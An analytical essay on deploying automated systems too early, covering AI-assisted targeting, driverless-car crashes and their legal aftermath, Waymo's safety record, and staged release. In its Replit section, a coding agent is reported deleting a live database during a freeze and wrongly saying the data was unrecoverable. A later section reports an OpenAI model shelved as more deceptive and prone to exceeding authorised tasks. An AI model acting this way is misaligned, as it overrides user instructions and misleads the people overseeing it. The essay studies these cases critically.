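On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Other counts are higher, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though a criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof.

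There is good evidence that the missiles were American. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighboring naval base the same day, and fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Outdated targeting data likely led to the strike on the school. Air Force Times, citing satellite analysis by Amnesty International, reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. A preliminary US inquiry reportedly found the United States at fault and outdated data a possible cause. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry appeared to show that the US military had carried out the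 strike. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not published the inquiry.

AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Central Command was using Maven and Claude to rank targets that day, and in March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision.

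Even if Petraeus is right that a person made the decision, that doesn't by itself settle responsibility, since a person also decided to fire at the Tornado. It matters more whether the person who approved the strike had any realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers with old information, and no reason to compare old and new satellite pictures, would have had little cause to doubt that the site was military. Software that ranks targets from the same records would repeat the mistake faster. But people working from the records alone could also have made it, as they did in earlier wars, so outdated data by itself doesn't show that AI was to blame.

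Whether the military deployed Maven too early depends partly on how it was tested. Outdated records are common in war, so a realistic test would have included some, such as a record of a barracks that had become a clinic, and measured how often the software and its users caught the change. The public does not know whether anyone ran such a test. Pentagon investigators began interviewing service members involved in the strike after the inquiry opened in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They could establish whether Maven put the school on the target list, who checked that listing, and how long that person had. By late October, the Pentagon had released none of their findings.

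## Driverless car crashes before investigators and courts

The public record is much fuller on driverless car crashes than on military strikes. Civilian crash investigators in the United States normally publish their findings, and victims and their families can sue, whereas the Pentagon can keep an inquiry into one of its own strikes secret for months. Three American cases, involving Uber, Cruise and Tesla, are documented from the crash to a legal outcome.

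### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV traveling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's data.

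| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
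| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second pause began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ended; alarm sounded, gentle slowing planned |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never recognized that she was walking into the car's path. It predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement. The programmers had also not accounted for jaywalking, so the software would not have assumed that she meant to cross the road there even if it had correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

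Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorized dummies that entered the road outside crosswalks, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. Uber therefore needed no further test to learn that its software had to handle them.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but this was weak evidence that they were safe. Even if the software had driven the full 11-mile loop every time, the total would be only about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that distance without a death can't rule out a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

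### The pause and the disabled brakes

When the software finally registered a coming collision, it held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The pause also gave the safety driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert her. If the car could still avoid the crash after the pause, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

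The pause probably mattered less than Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. The police estimated that the car and the road surface allowed much harder braking. By their figures, a full stop from 43 mph would have taken about 68 feet, and the car had about 73 feet left. Because brakes take a moment to build up force, the car might still have hit Herzberg at low speed.

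The car could have stopped in time if it had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path earlier. It was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected her, and even within Uber's limits it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet.

Volvo had also equipped the SUV with automatic emergency braking that could recognize pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing center, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. Uber had put the cars on public roads without resolving the conflict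 between the two systems, although it could be resolved. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo how the systems could share the brakes.

### A thousand employees and no safety department

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed each safety driver, but managers seldom checked the video. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

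Vasquez was not one of the 18. On the night of the crash, she spent about a third of her driving time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from her streaming account show a television program playing throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

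The NTSB identified Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road, possibly while impaired by drugs. The board does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

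### Why only the safety driver faced charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and soon closed its testing program in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). The criminal case took five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they sent the file to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighboring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She asked for more expert work on what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

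Polk didn't explain her conclusion about Uber, but a case against the company faced two clear obstacles. Arizona let companies test cars with a safety driver on board without applying for approval or submitting a safety plan, so Uber had no testing rule to break. A homicide charge would have required a gross departure from reasonable care, which is hard to prove against a company when different people chose the braking limits, turned off the Volvo system and removed the second crew member. Polk also wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

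Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, before any jury trial, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on one phone while the program played on another, and argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

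### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already discussed the Tempe crash as an example of a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

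Elish's main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on a misleading one. The Air France pilots suddenly had to take manual control when ice blocked the speed sensors, and two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring an autopilot. Early news coverage blamed the people in both cases. Elish doesn't claim operators are always blamed. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the technicians had no way to see the fault.

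Vasquez is a harder case than any of these, because she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. She was also breaking a rule she knew, and she had deliberately set up a phone before the drive. She wasn't a moral crumple zone if the term requires an innocent person, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had at least done what the Army trained them to do.

But Elish's definition concerns how blame compares with control, and it fits better here. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times under the software's control. Bad working conditions and a bad choice can both contribute to a death, so Visual Expert, a site on human vision and accidents, goes too far in arguing that the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation contradicts its decision to name her as the cause. Still, replacing Vasquez with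 another driver would have made one car safer, while a second crew member or working Volvo brakes would have protected people from every car in the fleet. Uber controlled most of the risk, but Vasquez received the only criminal sentence. She deserved some blame and probably also took some that belonged to others.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On October 2, 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

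Engineers from Exponent, a consulting firm hired by Cruise, found that the software had tracked the woman accurately before the collision but then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere useful to go. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally get out and look. Like the standby rule that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown, pulling over was a safety measure that did harm in a situation its designers had not anticipated.

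By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published in January 2024. Staff then briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, by video call. They tried to play a recording of the whole crash, but the part with the dragging didn't play, and nobody mentioned the dragging. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that omitted it, although the form called for a description of events after the crash. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video that day, but its second report, ten days later, did not correct the first, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

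Sending the video makes a simple cover-up less likely. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. But Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm also represented GM, whose internal discussions the report hardly covers. He thought Cruise had plainly misled the public, because it decided not to correct its first press statement after learning of the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The admission was part of a deal with prosecutors, but it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent.

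California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing both the safety of the cars and the missing information. Cruise recalled its software, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The state's utilities commission could have fined it $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500. NHTSA then fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in the criminal case, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement's terms within three years. Press reports put the injured woman's settlement between $8 million and $12 million.

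GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited cost and competition, so the crash wasn't the only reason for the closure. But losing its California permits had stopped Cruise's driverless service in its home city while Waymo kept expanding there.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

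McGee settled with the victims separately, and their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Their lawyer also told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla answered that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

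In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Under Florida law Tesla owed only its own share, which was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Without the punitive damages, it would have owed less than that, about $42.6 million.

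Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. That is a weak defense for a company selling an unusual product, because the industry may not yet have a standard for that product's risks.

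The punitive award is more vulnerable. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was mainly at fault. A company can contribute less than a driver to a crash and still have behaved recklessly, but Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is a demanding test. The attorneys general of three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the victims' loss, but the $200 million award would already be under the limit if it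 counted the whole loss.

### Who paid, and for what

| Case | For the harm | For unsafe design or testing | For misleading a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Private settlement | No fine or charge; Arizona suspended its testing | None |
| Cruise | Reported $8–12 million | Permits suspended, partly on this ground | About $2.1 million |
| Tesla | $42.6 million, under appeal | $200 million in punitive damages, under appeal | None |

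No government fined any of these companies for putting a system on the road with too little testing. The only fines were against Cruise for what it told officials. They came to about 0.02% of what GM had spent on the company, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Only the Miami jury imposed a large financial penalty for the design and sale of the system itself, and Tesla may never have to pay it.

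Prosecutors could punish Cruise for its report because the form required certain facts and the report left them out. To punish Uber for inadequate testing, prosecutors would have needed a standard for adequate testing, and the NTSB found that the federal government had none for automated driving. Without such a standard, a company's strongest legal incentive is to report a crash honestly, which is useful but comes too late to help the person who was hit.

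### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can count as self-driving only if the government authorizes it before release. It must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. Death counts can't show before release whether a car meets this standard, so regulators will still have to rely on simulation and safety cases.

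A company must answer for how each authorized car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but they must take over when it properly asks them to. Authorities can fine the company or suspend its authorization. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, becomes a crime, with a heavier penalty if it leads to death or serious injury. Under an earlier law, from 2018, an automated car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

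These rules would clearly have covered a service like Cruise's. They would have protected Vasquez less, because a prototype with a safety driver isn't an authorized self-driving car, and the person supervising it keeps a driver's duties. McGee would also have remained responsible for his driving, since Autopilot requires constant supervision. But the Act makes it an offense to market such a system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself, which is close to the complaint about Autopilot's name.

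The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. Under a timetable announced in June 2025, the government aimed to issue permits for small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to win compensation when any product causes harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

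A victim who can't see the code or the data will find it difficult to prove that driving software was defective, so courts will be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

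A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defense in some cases. The defense depends on whether the defect could have been discovered at all, not on how expensive another test would have been, so Uber could hardly have used it for software that didn't account for jaywalkers.

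The directive would also divide compensation differently in a case like Benavides, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a third party, such as McGee, shares the fault. If a court found the car defective and valued the losses as the Miami jury did, Tesla would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla's total would be lower than $243 million, even though it would pay three times as much in compensation.

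Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so European courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

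## Records of systems in everyday use

A court case can reconstruct one crash in detail, but measuring how often a company's cars crash requires counting crashes and miles over a long period of ordinary use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the largest such record for cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. That works out to about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

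Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police crash reports and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. They also raised the human rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, which favors Waymo, the reduction would still be about 74%.

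San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but nearly 60% of the injury crashes its cars are estimated to have avoided, because the human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the estimated overall reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 75%.

Another possible bias is that robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of the driverless cars in federal crash reports had no passengers. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes setting off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This is a good answer, especially since Waymo did not correct the human airbag figures for unreported crashes.

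The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Even if sober, attentive driving halved the number of injury crashes among human drivers, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than they would.

Deaths are still too rare to compare, since human drivers would kill only about three people over 271 million miles. Waymo therefore includes deaths among crashes with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. Its cars were in three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. The large drop in serious injuries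 still makes a drop in deaths likely.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, while people often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

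IIHS's injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, but the two analyses differ on San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right. Still, San Francisco is the place to start testing Waymo's method.

IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports, so it checked the company's analysis more than its data. Companies also write the descriptions in those reports, and the wording can mislead. Jang examined 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read the companies' descriptions identified only seven of them. Even so, underreporting could explain Waymo's result only if the company had hidden more than 800 injury crashes. The people hurt, their lawyers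 and their insurers would have noticed, and hiding even one crash can have serious consequences for a company, as it did for Cruise.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence doesn't cover freeways, which the analysis leaves out, or snow, which is rare in those cities.

### School buses

The 82% figure also combines every software version since the service began, so it can hide a version that is worse at something. Waymo released such a version on August 20, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The new version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes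 calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while children might be crossing.

Waymo put the new version on most of its cars in mid-September. The first known incident came on September 22, and engineers found the cause in October. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for passing school buses, though they hadn't hit anyone.

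The update may not have been enough to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. They passed more in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB opened an investigation. NHTSA began its own review of the repair in November 2026. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

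None of the 12 cited incidents appears in Waymo's injury statistics, because the cars passed school buses without crashing. People learned about the problem from citations, Waymo's monitoring of its own fleet, and the school districts' own counts. A safety record based only on crashes would not have shown the problem until a car hit a child.

### Closed freeway lanes

Incidents in construction zones led California to ban Waymo from its freeways. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars,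 began installing new software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25.

The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a repair.

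There were 13 incidents in 38 days before the June software and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The fleet had grown in between, so we can't say whether the rate per freeway mile fell without knowing the miles driven in each period. The two recalls also may not count incidents in the same way. The incidents came in clusters and were not independent, since the cars were running the same software.

Whether Waymo put its cars on freeways too early depends on what its earlier tests covered. The case against the June restart is stronger. By then Waymo knew that its cars misread construction zones, and it could have tested the new software on a closed track with many layouts of cones and signs. If it did, the layouts apparently didn't include the ones the cars misread in October. Nobody was hurt, but a road worker standing behind the cones has little protection from a car at freeway speed.

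Waymo's other recalls also concern situations that are rare for one car but common for a large fleet. In May 2026 it recalled cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). It restricted driving in bad weather until it had a repair. The second November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

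### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter and harder to judge. Its Cybercab robotaxi was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, on test runs with a driver on board (Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

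Eight crashes could be many or few, depending on the miles driven. The rate for the four driverless crashes would be 10 per million miles if they happened over 400,000 miles, but 1 per million if they happened over 4 million. IIHS reported in July 2026 that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies could calculate their crash rates. These numbers are therefore not enough to rank Tesla's robotaxis above or below Waymo's.

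Tesla discloses some details of individual crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 federal report that a robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger reportedly sought medical care. But Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about Tesla's driver-assistance crashes. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 of these robotaxis. The petition's evidence is three links to videos, which may show real violations but can't show how common they are.

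A robotaxi company can avoid an unfavorable comparison by keeping its mileage secret, since publishing it would make the company's failures easier to measure. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring every robotaxi company to report its driverless miles along with its crashes.

### The Replit database

Software agents have no equivalent of the mileage recorded for driverless cars, and their developers don't have to report every failure to a public database. Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from users' accounts. In one of the best-known cases, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025.

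Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application by describing what he wanted in plain English. The Register and Fortune reported on what happened that month. Over the first week or so, Lemkin was impressed by the agent's speed but also caught it inventing data, including records of nonexistent people. He then declared a freeze and told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission.

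During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent acknowledged the deletion and told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

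The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this isn't good evidence of the cause. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behavior without access to what caused it, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The database logs are better evidence of which command ran and when.

Replit's release fits the definition of premature deployment fairly well. Programmers had kept development and live databases apart for decades because people also run the wrong command. Replit could have foreseen without new research that an agent with access to live data might delete it, and the fix Masad announced was a standard precaution. A written instruction to the agent was a poor substitute for blocking its access to the live database, because the agent could ignore it.

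We can't infer from this case how often coding agents delete databases. Lemkin's loss became news because he has a large audience, and an equally large loss by someone with few followers might have gone unreported.

### What agent developers publish

Users would depend less on stories like Lemkin's if developers published their safety tests. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

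These counts measure disclosure rather than testing, because a developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. But when nothing is published, a customer deciding whether to give the agent access to a payroll system can't tell whether it was tested. It also matters whether the developer tested the agent or only the model inside it, because a model that gives sensible answers in a chat window may behave differently when it can run commands, as the Replit case shows.

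### A model that OpenAI held back

Tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

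OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals kept releasing models, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety tests. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions to have access to their files. OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard. Outsiders can see that the standard was strict enough to stop one model, but not whether it would stop every model that should be stopped.

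The faults were also common enough to show up in testing. A model that exceeds its instructions once in a million tasks would probably pass those tests, and its users would be the first to see the fault.

### Staged release in Utah

When tests can't settle whether a system is ready, it can be released in stages. Utah approved a pilot of this kind in October 2026. It allows Nolla Health to use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

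During the first stage, each time the physician changes a prescription, the patient avoids a mistake and the company learns about it. In the second stage, the company learns of a mistake after the patient has the prescription, so the mistake can do some harm before anyone corrects it.

Common mistakes are more likely than rare ones to appear during the stages. The table shows the chance that a given kind of mistake will occur at least once among the patients whose prescriptions a physician reviews.

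| How often the mistake occurs | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the AI often recommends a cream that is too strong, physicians will notice within the first 100 patients, and those patients will have suffered little more than irritated skin. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 prescriptions will probably not occur until long after the full reviews have ended. If physicians then check one prescription in ten, they will miss nine out of ten such mistakes unless a patient complains. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000.

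The table also depends on physicians recognizing every mistake, but a physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully. Some harms appear only weeks after treatment starts, so a pilot that recruits 500 patients in a month could reach its last stage before the first patients return with side effects.

### Rules for stopping

Each stage of the pilot ends after a set number of patients, but the organizers also have to decide which results would stop the pilot. Suppose they agree to stop if they find three or more serious mistakes among the first 100 patients. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, the rule will stop the pilot about 88% of the time. If the true figure is 1%, the rule will stop the pilot about 8% of the time, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of catching the worse system. As with a weapons test, the organizers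 should set this limit on mistakes before they begin.

After the June repair, Waymo could have committed to suspending freeway service in California once its cars had entered closed lanes three times. They had done so eight times by November 6, so this rule would have suspended the service before the three incidents on November 9 and the attempt to pass the police.

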